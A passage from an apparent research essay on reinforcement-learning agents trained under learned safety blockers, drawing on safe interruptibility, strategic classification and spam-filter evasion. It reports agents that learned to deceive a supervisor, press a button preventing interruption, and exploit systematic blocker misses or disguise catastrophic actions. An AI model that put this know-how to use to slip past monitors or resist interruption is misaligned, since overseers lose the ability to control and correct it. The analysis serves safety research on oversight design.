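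They ran each of four algorithms 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it and had the task aborted every time. They earned less than an honest agent would have but never adapted. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there for a small reward. The evolution strategy found the most profitable policy, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. It learned to deceive the supervisor by keeping whatever scored well, though it needed far more training data than the others.

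In a second environment, an agent could press a button that stopped a supervisor from interrupting it. The evolution strategy and empirical Sarsa learned to press the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not. Ignoring overrides was a disadvantage in a third environment, where a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they did not account for the loss of control, while the other two algorithms avoided it.

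These environments have a handful of states, and the algorithms either kept a separate value for every state and action or searched over a small table of probabilities. The experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how strongly the same tendencies would appear in a large neural network. They do show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce an agent that maximises its reward.

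Langlois and Everitt write that the agents that earned the least reward were arguably the best ones to have, because their failed attempts made the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer. Similarly, while an agent keeps proposing forbidden actions, a blocker's log records what the agent would do if nobody stopped it. Once the agent has adapted, the log shows no blocked actions, whether the agent has become safe or has found a forbidden action that the blocker fails to catch.

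### Safe interruptibility and its price

The result about Q-learning comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot's learning counts these interruptions as part of the task, the average reward for the outdoor job is only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, which the human didn't intend to teach it.

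Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns, despite interruptions, to act as well as possible assuming nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which samples the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the one forced on it. Langlois and Everitt's virtual Sarsa generalises this change.

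The proof has a condition that matters a great deal for catastrophes. To learn the value of an action, Q-learning must see it executed again and again, so the supervisor cannot interrupt every time. Orseau and Armstrong let each interruption go ahead with a probability θ that starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time. One schedule that satisfies their proof is

θ = 1 − c / √n

where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the supervisor would stand aside about 200 times in the first 10,000 visits to a state where it should always intervene. That may be tolerable for a robot in the rain. If the interruption prevents a fatal collision, it defeats the purpose of having a blocker.

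If the blocker never lets the action through, the theorem does not apply. The agent's estimate for a blocked action stays at its starting value or, in a neural network, changes with the estimates for similar actions. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof for Q-learning requires the same condition, and they point out that ordinary random exploration does not guarantee it when a supervisor can change the action.

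Safe interruptibility also has a different aim from the Atari scheme, which penalizes the agent for vetoed actions so that it learns to avoid them. An agent that learned nothing from its overrides would always need the blocker.

### Stumbling on a miss

Ignoring overrides removes the agent's incentive to look for a way past the blocker. It doesn't protect against a way past that the agent finds by accident, because when the blocker misses an action, there is no override to ignore.

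Suppose an agent has three options in some state. A safe action earns 0. Catastrophe A would earn 10, but the blocker always replaces it with the safe action. Catastrophe B earns 8, and the blocker always misses it. There is no penalty. An agent that maximises reward directly settles on B, because proposing A earns 0 and proposing B earns 8.

A Q-learning agent's behaviour depends on whether it has seen A executed. If it has, perhaps because A got through before the blocker was in place, it estimates A at 10 and B at 8. It keeps proposing A, the blocker keeps stopping it, and the agent causes no catastrophe outside its random exploration. Indifference to overrides helps in this case, because the agent has no reason to prefer the option that passes. But if the blocker has never let A through, the agent has no evidence that A is worth anything. If its estimate for A is still at a starting value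 of 0, then once it tries B during random exploration, it records a reward of 8 and chooses B as readily as the direct maximiser does.

The better the blocker is at stopping A, the less likely the agent is to be held up by proposing A. So the protection is weakest when the blocker is perfect except for one systematic miss.

Langlois and Everitt suggest that understanding how algorithms respond to overrides could help avoid problems like the one in Road Runner. They are right about an agent that changes its behaviour to escape vetoes, but the Road Runner exploit also earned extra points, apart from any benefit of escaping vetoes. A Q-learning agent that wandered into the top right-hand corner and died there would have received the same points, and its update would have counted them like any other reward.

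### How a penalty brings the blocker back

All of this assumed that the agent learns from the executed action and its ordinary reward. With the Atari scheme's penalty, a Q-learning agent also lowers its estimate for the action it proposed towards −P. The blocker's decisions now affect the values the agent learns, so the proof that Q-learning ignores overrides no longer applies. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that if the agent observes the action it proposed instead of the one executed, the override becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to account for it.

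In the three-option example, a penalty of 100 makes Q-learning unsafe even in the one situation where it had been safe. The agent may have seen A earn 10, but repeated vetoes lower its estimate for A to −100. It then switches to B, the best option without a penalty.

This happened in the Atari experiments. In Space Invaders, the agent that stayed to the left of its first barrier, where it received no vetoes, was trained with Double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. According to the theory of overrides alone, it should have ignored the vetoes, but it learned where they occurred from the penalty.

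Engineers who build safety filters for robots face the same design choice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three common options. They can add the filter only after training, but then the policy may never learn to be safe. They can run the filter during training and have the agent learn from the executed actions, which makes exploration safer but may leave the policy dependent on the filter. Or they can include a signal from the filter in training, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

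The third approach tends to work best on ordinary measures. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of learning under a filter on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five algorithms and ten runs of each. Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened improved training. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why. Their filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so many different unsafe actions lead to the same executed action and the same reward. The agent gets no indication of which of them was closer to being safe. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction,

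w‖u − u_safe‖²

supplies the missing information. Here u is the proposed action, u_safe the executed one and w a weight. The penalty steers the policy away from actions that trigger the filter.

In both of these studies the filters were computed from a model of the system and came with a guarantee, so any action they left uncorrected was safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states that an optimal policy never proposes an action that the filter would correct, so every action it takes is safe. With a learned blocker, an optimal policy still avoids corrections, but its actions may be unsafe because the blocker can fail to catch some unsafe actions. These draw no penalty, so the penalty pushes the agent towards them as well as towards safe actions. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction might make this worse, since it pushes the agent towards the nearest action that passes,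 which could be an unsafe one that the blocker misses.

Leaving out the penalty also has a drawback, because a reward-maximising agent then loses nothing when an attempt fails. The pay-off condition therefore favours trying even when the blocker's errors are random. A designer could remove the incentive to avoid vetoes by using a Q-learning agent with no penalty and recording only the actions actually executed. But the agent would keep proposing catastrophes and would probably perform worse. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which restates Langlois and Everitt's model in causal terms, observes that ignoring what one knows about an override is generally suboptimal. Anyone who selects training methods by the reward they achieve will therefore tend to select methods that adapt to overrides.

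### The algorithms behind current agents

Most current agents built on language models learn by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly rather than through a table of action values. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), these are the most common reinforcement-learning methods for language models after their initial training. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of these methods, PPO as the long-standing default and the newer GRPO as an efficient alternative for agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says GRPO is rapidly becoming the standard.

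A policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction

∇J(π) = E[Ψ(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

where Ψ measures how much better things went than expected. The update makes an action more likely if good results followed it and less likely if bad results did. When a is the action that the agent proposed and Ψ reflects what actually happened, this is a step towards higher reward in the world with the blocker in it. Policy gradients of this form therefore behave like direct reward maximisation: they adapt to overrides, with or without a penalty.

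Markgraf and colleagues show that, for stochastic policies and a commonly used estimator of Ψ, the updates are identical whether the designer views a filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Their proof covers basic policy-gradient methods but not what PPO adds to them.

The form of the update matters, though, because a program could record the executed action as the agent's choice. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a problem where a supervisor favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE earned less reward than the four other algorithms they tested, and they left a precise explanation to future work. The result may not apply to blockers, because that supervisor reacted to the policy's probabilities, while a blocker judges a single proposed action. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that search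 over policies, which now dominate, can easily be made safely interruptible.

If a blocker refuses a language-model agent's command and returns an error message, the transcript by default keeps the command as the agent's own output and records the error message as an observation. Training on that transcript treats the blocker as part of the environment.

The humanoid robot controller in *FAITH* is a similar case. It learns by PPO from the actions it proposes, while a learned filter corrects them. The task reward doesn't penalize corrections, but the policy still adapts to the filter because the corrections change what happens next. In a walking task, the robot avoided violations 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it would have earned without the filter, so an agent can adapt to a learned filter and remain safe. However, this filter had an advantage over an Atari blocker because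 it kept learning from a direct measure of harm during training, which gave it a chance to correct a miss that the policy had begun to exploit. *FAITH* acknowledges that such training is guaranteed to find the best safe policy only if the filter is perfect.

GRPO makes it possible to calculate how strongly training would reinforce a miss. The method samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each an advantage, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose that 15 of 16 attempts are safe and earn 0, while one uses a systematic miss and earns 10. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 2.42, so the successful attempt has an advantage of

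(10 − 0.625) / 2.42 ≈ 3.9

An extra reward of 0.1 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gain. When the other attempts all score the same, training strongly reinforces an attempt that the blocker misses, even if the miss adds only a tiny reward. In practice, rewards for the same task usually vary for other reasons, and that variation can outweigh a small gain.

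At first, a penalty in the same group weakens the push toward the miss. If one of the 15 other attempts proposes a blocked catastrophe and loses 100, the standard deviation rises to about 24.5. The advantage of the miss falls to about 0.6, against 0.2 for the safe attempts, and most of the update discourages the blocked action. Once the agent stops proposing blocked actions, the penalties disappear from its groups, and the advantage of the miss returns to 3.9.

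## Strategic classification and the cost of passing a rule

An agent usually has to change something about a catastrophic action to get it past a blocker, and the change may reduce the agent's reward. If every change that gets the action past the blocker loses more reward than the catastrophe would bring, the agent gains nothing by making one. Researchers in strategic classification study the same problem with people, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. They ask how strict a rule has to be when people can change the features it uses to classify them, at some loss to themselves.

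### The Jury and the Contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model, building on earlier games between spam filters and spammers. Its opening example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to help choose its pupils. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chances of admission.

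The model is a game between the Jury, which designs a classifier, and the Contestant, which represents everyone the classifier judges. Each member of a population X has features x and a true label h(x), which is +1 for those the Jury should accept and −1 for the rest. A cost function c(x, y) gives the amount the Contestant loses by changing features x into y. The Jury publishes a classifier f, and the Contestant then chooses, for every x, the features Δ(x) to present instead.

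The Jury's pay-off is the share of the population it judges correctly:

Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

The classifier sees the new features, but the correct answer is still the label of the original ones. The Contestant's pay-off is the average verdict minus the average cost:

E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))]

The Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection (−1) into an acceptance (+1). Its best response is therefore to keep x if f accepts it, and otherwise to switch to the lowest-cost features that f accepts, provided the switch costs less than 2.

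The Jury moves first, so it can choose f with this response in mind. Hardt and colleagues call the highest pay-off it can reach the strategic maximum:

OPT = max over f of Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

where Δ is the best response to f. A classifier that reaches this maximum may misjudge many members of the population as they stand, because it relies on them to move.

To apply the game to a blocker, let x be the action the agent would take if nobody checked it, and let Δ(x) be the version the agent proposes. Acceptance means the blocker allows Δ(x).

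### Easy and hard costs

How well the Jury can do depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This holds even if the Jury knows every true label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. The Jury could settle for a local optimum, a classifier it cannot improve by changing its verdict on any single point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding one is also hard in the worst case. Neither result shows that a typical blocker is hard to design, since worst cases can be contrived.

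The problem becomes easy when the cost is separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, each state has a cost c₂, and moving to a state with a higher c₂ costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. Moves between states with the same c₂ are also free, so the Jury gains nothing from a complicated boundary. Anyone who can cover the cost of reaching the accepted state with the lowest c₂ will be accepted. The Jury can therefore just set a threshold on c₂, and it can find a nearly optimal one efficiently from labelled examples, even when the true classifier h is computationally hard to learn.

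A rule of this kind uses only features that are hard to change, however well the easily changed ones predicted the label before anyone adapted. An ordinary blocker is trained to use whatever best predicted the overseer's vetoes, regardless of how easily an agent could change it. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) reports that a class of rules can be easy to learn from ordinary data but stop being learnable once inputs shift in response, although suitable geometric structure restores learnability.

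### An experiment with spam reviews

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 user reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam. They used the 15 most informative of 60 features and scaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues then assigned a cost to changing each feature, based on the revenue a spammer would lose. Deleting a web address defeats the message's purpose, so reducing the number of addresses by one standard deviation cost 1. Gaining followers also cost 1 per standard deviation. Adding words or capital letters cost 0.1, because a spammer can write longer messages without losing much. They described the exact values as rather arbitrary.

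They compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, a standard method known to be accurate on these data. They simulated the spammers' best responses and varied how much the spammers were willing to game the classifier. They also gave their own algorithm an inaccurate cost function, with random noise added and part of the true cost left out. Their classifier still beat the standard one, even when the spammers gamed only a little. A hybrid of the two often did better still.

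The result is encouraging for designers who know roughly what is hard to change. But no real spammer responded to either classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether spammers behave like the Contestant.

### How far the threshold has to move

To see how a separable cost affects a blocker, suppose that every action has a risk score from 0 to 100 and that actions scoring 50 or more are catastrophic. The agent can change an action's score without changing the harm the action does. Lowering the score costs the agent 0.1 per point, and passing the blocker is worth 2 to it.

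The agent will then shift an action's score by up to 20 points. If the blocker stops every action that scores 50 or more, the agent can disguise a catastrophic action that scores 65 so that it scores 49, at a cost of 1.6. If scores are spread evenly, 40% of catastrophic actions get through.

To stop them all, the designer has to lower the threshold to 30. Shifting an action from 50 to the threshold would then cost the full 2, which leaves no profit. But safe actions that score between 30 and 50 now fail too, unless the agent also shifts them. The table shows how the threshold depends on the cost, again with evenly spread scores.

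| Cost per point | Largest shift worth making | Highest score the blocker can allow | Safe actions that must shift or be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 points | 40 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20 points | 30 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 40 points | 10 | 80% |
| Below 0.04 | More than 50 points | None | 100%, and shifting does not help |

As the cost approaches zero, the only safe rule is to block everything. The same happens if the cost stays at 0.1 per point and the prize grows. When passing is worth 10, the agent will shift an action by up to 100 points, so no threshold is safe. The designer therefore needs to know the lowest cost of disguising a catastrophe and the most an agent could gain from one.

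In the game of Hardt and colleagues, a threshold of 30 is perfectly accurate because every safe action above it shifts and passes, at an average cost of 1. Dong, Roth and colleagues objected to such solutions in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) because a spam filter designed this way might work only if honest senders also disguised their mail. In their own model, only the spammers adapt. A reinforcement-learning agent falls between these two models. It proposes both safe and catastrophic actions, and training can teach it to shift either kind. But until it learns to shift the safe ones, the blocker stops 40% of them, which may keep the agent from learning its task at all.

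A strict threshold blocks few harmless actions if few actions score near the boundary. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents algorithms that look for the widest gap between good and bad cases. They guarantee that the classifier makes finitely many mistakes and that agents manipulate their features finitely many times, provided there is a clean gap and the cost of manipulation per unit of distance is known. The paper gives examples of the guarantees failing when its assumptions do not hold.

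### What passing costs a trained agent

A trained agent that disguises its behavior can lose reward, incur penalties while it searches for a disguise, and use up exploration.

The reward an agent gives up by behaving safely corresponds to the spammer's lost revenue, and the agent loses it every time. Suppose a delivery robot saves a minute by driving fast through a crowd. Slowing to walking pace would satisfy the blocker but lose the minute. If the blocker fails to recognise crowds seen from a low angle, though, the robot can tilt its camera and still save the minute. Features unrelated to the harm are often unrelated to the task too, so an agent can change them without losing reward. The Road Runner agent, for example, died in a corner that the blocker misjudged and still earned its points for dying.

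Camera images contain many such features. Even so, not every blocker belongs in the bottom row of the table, because a change that requires no sacrifice from the agent helps it only if the change also lowers the danger score. A blocker's row depends on the least the agent must give up to lower that score.

Penalties and exploration mostly come once, before the agent finds a disguise that works. If an agent makes 500 failed attempts, each with a penalty of 1, and then finds a disguise that brings a reward of 10 each time, it recovers the loss after 50 successes. A person might weigh this up in advance, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not. Each penalty just makes similar proposals less likely. If blocked actions surround a miss, the penalties may steer the agent away before it gets there, even though the rewards would have far exceeded the penalties from the search. If the miss lies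 next to safe actions, random exploration can reach it without any penalty.

A large penalty can therefore make a disguise harder to find without raising the cost of using it. Anagnostides and colleagues describe an extension of the game in which the Jury also sets the Contestant's costs, through sanctions and audits. An audit can punish the Contestant for a disguise that has already worked, which the penalty in the Atari scheme cannot do.

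The cost of gaming a rule may also fall over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose present decisions affect the future cost of gaming in ways the firm cannot fully predict, and cites evidence that lax oversight lowers that cost. Something similar could happen in training. An agent that has learned one way past the blocker needs less exploration to find variations on it, so a repair that closes only the original route may not last.

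### Gaming and improvement

The shifts described so far only made the agent's behavior look safe, but a robot that slows down to satisfy the blocker does become safer, as the designer wanted.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) drew this distinction formally in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They give the example of a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions change the verdict and leave the skill as it was. Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

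I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality that the designer cares about. If I(f) is positive, f encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues show that a classifier can rely on features that don't cause the outcome without encouraging gaming. Suppose a blocker has learned to stop the delivery robot when its camera image is blurred, because the robots vetoed in the record were usually moving fast, which blurs the image. Blur doesn't cause harm, but if slowing down is the easiest way to get a sharp image, the robot will learn to slow down. If it can also shorten the camera's exposure time, it can get a sharp image at full speed.

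Their own example has a cause X, a quality Y = X + noise, and a by-product Z = Y + noise. The classifier rewards only Z. Changing X and Z by the amounts in a vector a costs ½aᵀCa, where C is a symmetric, positive definite matrix with determinant 1. The best response changes X by −C₁₂ and Z by C₁₁, so

I(f) = −C₁₂

When C₁₂ is negative, changing the cause and the by-product together is easier than changing the by-product alone, so people improve even though the classifier uses only the by-product.

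I(f) is an average, so it can be misleading about catastrophes. It would still be positive if a blocker made most of an agent's actions safer but the agent disguised one lethal kind. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for an individual with given features, which is closer to what a blocker needs.

Miller and colleagues then prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. A record of vetoes is passive observation, which in general cannot settle that. It shows that blur and vetoes go together, but not whether removing the blur would prevent a collision. Experiments can help, such as changing the exposure time in a simulator and counting the collisions. Miller and colleagues do not claim that their theorem makes the task impossible, and *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* gives efficient algorithms that avoid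 the difficulty in a linear setting.

A designer who does know the causes can do much better. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study rules that use only causal features. They assume that hidden factors can make the true outcome uncertain only within a limited region, and that people can leave that region with bounded effort. A strict enough rule then leads people to move to where the outcome is certain to be good. Once they have adapted, the rule makes no errors, even if they become willing to put in more effort. A bigger prize defeated the blocker in the threshold example, but under these assumptions a more motivated agent can pass only by becoming safer.

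The Pong blocker may have worked partly for this reason, since the agent could not make the paddle look higher without moving it up. Most blockers judge images that mix causes with by-products, without labels that distinguish the two.

A stricter threshold can also lead people to improve instead of gaming the rule, if gaming raises a score by only a limited amount. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either manipulate a score easily or improve with more effort, where improvement tends to raise the score further. Suppose cheating on an exam adds 10 points and studying adds 30. A student who would otherwise score 55 will cheat if the pass mark is 60. If the pass mark is 70, cheating would bring the student only to 65, so the student has to study or give up. The paper finds that a firm that anticipates these responses sets stricter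 thresholds, and that more people then choose to improve.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) links learning when agents can improve to classifiers that never accept an unqualified case, and *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) builds many of its algorithms on them. Such a classifier normally turns away many qualified people, but the damage is smaller if they can improve until it accepts them. A blocker that allows only clearly safe actions could work the same way, as long as the agent cannot fake clear safety, which the robot with the adjustable camera can do at any threshold.

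### When the agent does not know the rule

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes the field as still "far from being applicable in real social settings". Applying the field's models to a trained agent adds a further problem, because they assume a Contestant who knows the classifier and responds perfectly, whereas an agent sees only the verdicts on actions it has tried.

Hiding a rule is a weak defence even against people. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the outcomes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines whether secrecy helps a decision-maker who is still learning. In its model, people cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst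 case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. One reason is that people keep aiming at the old rule after the decision-maker has corrected it, so the new rule turns away some who could have met it.

A blocker that never changes avoids this problem, but keeping it secret gives no protection in the model, because the average of identical past rules is the current rule. However, the model overstates how much a reinforcement-learning agent knows. The agent has no list of past rules and knows the blocker only in the places it has explored, so it cannot exploit the blocker's misses until it discovers them.

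*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures that imperfect agents can also cause but perfect ones would not. Over-defence means guarding against shifts that never happen. If the agent in the threshold example has not learned to shift its scores, a threshold of 30 stops 40% of safe actions but prevents no more catastrophes than a threshold of 50. Under-defence means failing to guard against agents that shift their scores further than is rational. An exploring agent might shift a catastrophic action from 55 to 29 at a cost of 2.6. It loses 0.6 overall and will probably not repeat the shift, but the catastrophe has already happened.

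Lv and colleagues derive these failures from human biases, such as fear of loss, which a trained agent need not share. But random exploration is enough to produce the second kind. Shao and colleagues found something similar for a broad class of learning agents, including those that occasionally choose at random. A decision-maker facing such agents can keep making mistakes forever, even if some rule would be perfect against agents that always choose their best response.

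The idealised model may in one respect suit a trained agent better than it suits people. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argued in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly informed, rational agents would produce sudden jumps in a population's behaviour that researchers often do not observe. People differ in what they know and what resources they have, which would smooth out the response. A trained agent has a single policy, so a discovery can change its behaviour wherever the policy treats situations as similar. The late rise in the Road Runner death rate fits this pattern.

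### One agent and a fixed population

A designer who doesn't know the agent's costs could try to learn them by watching how it responds. In the model of Dong and colleagues, the learner knows neither the costs nor anyone's original features. In each round, it announces a rule, sees the altered features, and then learns the true label. For suitable costs, such as squared distance, its average loss approaches what the best fixed rule would have achieved after people responded to that rule.

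Methods like this still need some knowledge of the agent. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes one result that holds if the designer knows how far agents can shift, even if they do not respond rationally. In another, the designer need not know the size of the cost, but the agents must respond rationally. A designer may be unsure both how far a reinforcement-learning agent can shift and whether it will respond rationally.

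The number of possible disguises also matters. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) studied halving, a classic method that follows the majority of a list of candidate rules and discards those that turn out to be wrong. If one candidate is perfect, halving quickly stops making mistakes on ordinary data. With strategic agents, it can be wrong in every round, because the learner sees only the altered features and can't tell which candidates would have classified the original case correctly. Ahmadi and colleagues repaired the method but also proved that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, where Δ is the largest number of alternatives an agent can reach from one starting point. Δ is enormous for an agent that can alter camera images, although the bound describes the worst case.

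Choosing the rule at random can help, and it helps most when the agents see which rule was drawn and respond to it. Ahmadi and colleagues show that worst-case losses remain high if agents respond only to their overall chance of passing. A reinforcement-learning agent that averages over many attempts is closer to this second case. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) extends the study of random rules but assumes that the learner knows every possible manipulation in advance.

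These online methods all tolerate some mistakes and learn from the true label afterwards. A lender that makes a mistake loses some money but gains a useful example. If a blocker lets a catastrophe through, the example comes too late to prevent it, unless a person reviews the agent's proposals before they take effect, as the human did at the start of the Atari scheme.

The Jury's pay-off is also an average over a fixed population. A bank that wrongly accepts one applicant in a thousand will keep doing so at about that rate, because most applicants can't exploit the same error. An agent has much more control over which situations it enters and which actions it proposes. Hardt and colleagues guarantee a classifier whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the strategic maximum. But the errors allowed by that margin could all be catastrophes of one kind that benefits the agent, and the agent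 could learn to repeat them.

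## Spam filters and fraud detectors against opponents who adapt

Most results on strategic classification come from theorems and simulations, but operators of spam filters and fraud detectors have faced real opponents for more than twenty years. Their experience is the longest practical record of what happens to a learned classifier when someone profits from its misses. These classifiers lose accuracy as opponents adapt, but they stay useful because their operators can absorb some losses and keep repairing the classifiers, which is much harder for the designer of a catastrophe blocker.

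### A spammer who pays for every change

Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to get past them. Operators then repaired the filters by hand, and spammers found new ways around them. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to automate part of this repair by treating it as a game. Their game is a forerunner of the one between the Jury and the Contestant, but its moves come in a different order. The designer first trains a filter as if nobody would respond to it, the spammer alters messages to pass it, and the designer then adjusts the filter to those alterations.

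Let x be a message, y its true class, A(x) the message after the spammer has altered it, and C the filter. The filter's pay-off is

E[u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V]

where u_C is the value of a verdict given the truth, and V is the cost of measuring the features that the filter uses. For email V is close to zero. The spammer's pay-off is

E[u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where W is the manipulation cost, the total price of the changes.

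In the main experiment, the spammer earned 20 for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for most changes it made to a message. The filter earned 1 for each correct verdict and lost 1 for each spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked, because users mind losing real mail far more than seeing occasional spam.

The standard filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The simulated spammer looked for the cheapest set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold, and made them if they cost less than the message would earn. Dalvi and colleagues tested three schemes for pricing these changes on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages the filters missed when the penalty for a false alarm was 10.

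| Changes open to the spammer | Standard filter | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Additions at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Additions priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Substitutions at a fixed price each | 408 | 164 |

The standard filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing nearly all of it. The adjusted filter recovered almost completely in two cases and partly in the third. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

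P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

The adjusted filter treats a message as suspicious if it looks innocent only because of the changes that are easiest for a spammer to make. It also raised fewer false alarms. If spammers nearly always alter their messages, an unaltered message that looks a little like spam is probably legitimate.

These figures overstate the adjusted filter's performance, because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter predicted. Dalvi and colleagues assumed each side knows the other's pay-offs. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) object in *Adversarial classification* that this is unrealistic in security. Their method treats the opponent's pay-offs as uncertain and uses simulation to estimate how likely the opponent is to make each alteration.

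The objection is weaker for a trained agent, because engineers usually write its reward function and know what it gains from an outcome. But they don't know which changes would get a catastrophe past the blocker, or how little reward the agent would give up by making them. In the spam game, they could compute the gain of 20 but not how much each change would reduce it.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. In the version where every addition carried the same penalty for the spammer, the two sides never settled, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. Features that made messages look innocent in one round turned up in so much spam that the next filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers dropped those features, later filters counted them again, and the cycle repeated. The adjusted filter still beat the standard one in every round.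 Dalvi and colleagues concluded that such classifiers will always need regular human intervention.

### Drift that depends on the classifier

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier sees. If p_t(x, y) is the probability at time t of seeing features x with true label y, drift means that p_t and p_{t+1} differ noticeably. For example, shoppers buy different things in December, and a new payment page changes what every transaction looks like.

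Adversarial concept drift is change in the data that opponents cause by adapting to the classifier. According to Sethi and Kantardzic's *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), it affects only the malicious cases, depends on which classifier the operator has deployed, and is always meant to make that classifier fail. A shop with a different fraud detector would have seen different fraud but the same December rush. Standard methods for handling drift allow the data to change but, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, not as a function of the classifier.

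Deliberate evasion can harm a spam filter much more than an ordinary change in the email it receives. When Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on one collection of email and tested them on another, with different topics and senders, the results were only slightly worse. But a spammer who made a few well-chosen changes defeated the standard filter almost completely.

In real data the two kinds of drift are mixed. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary filter on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails collected between 1993 and 2007, then tested it on each later year and found that its performance fell steadily. Some of that fall must be ordinary drift, because people's legitimate mail also changed over those years. The decline was gentler on fake Amazon reviews, and Benfield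 and colleagues suggest this may be because the reviewers tried less hard to adapt.

They also trained filters against a simulated spammer. These filters did worse than the ordinary filter on mail up to about 2001 and better on later mail. The best versions added simulated spam equal to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training set, and adding 25% usually gave the worst results. Preparing for an opponent stronger than the real one reduces accuracy, which is the over-defence that Lv and colleagues describe.

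An agent that trains under a blocker also produces a mixture of ordinary and adversarial drift. As it gets better at its task, it reaches new states, which would happen with any blocker or with none. It may also drift towards whatever this particular blocker lets through, if that earns more reward. In Road Runner, the brief spikes in deaths that earned no reward look like ordinary drift, and the lasting exploit looks like adversarial drift. One of the three marks does not fit, however. Catching a fraudster does not change how honest customers behave, but an agent's safe and catastrophic behaviour come from the same policy, so training can change both at once.

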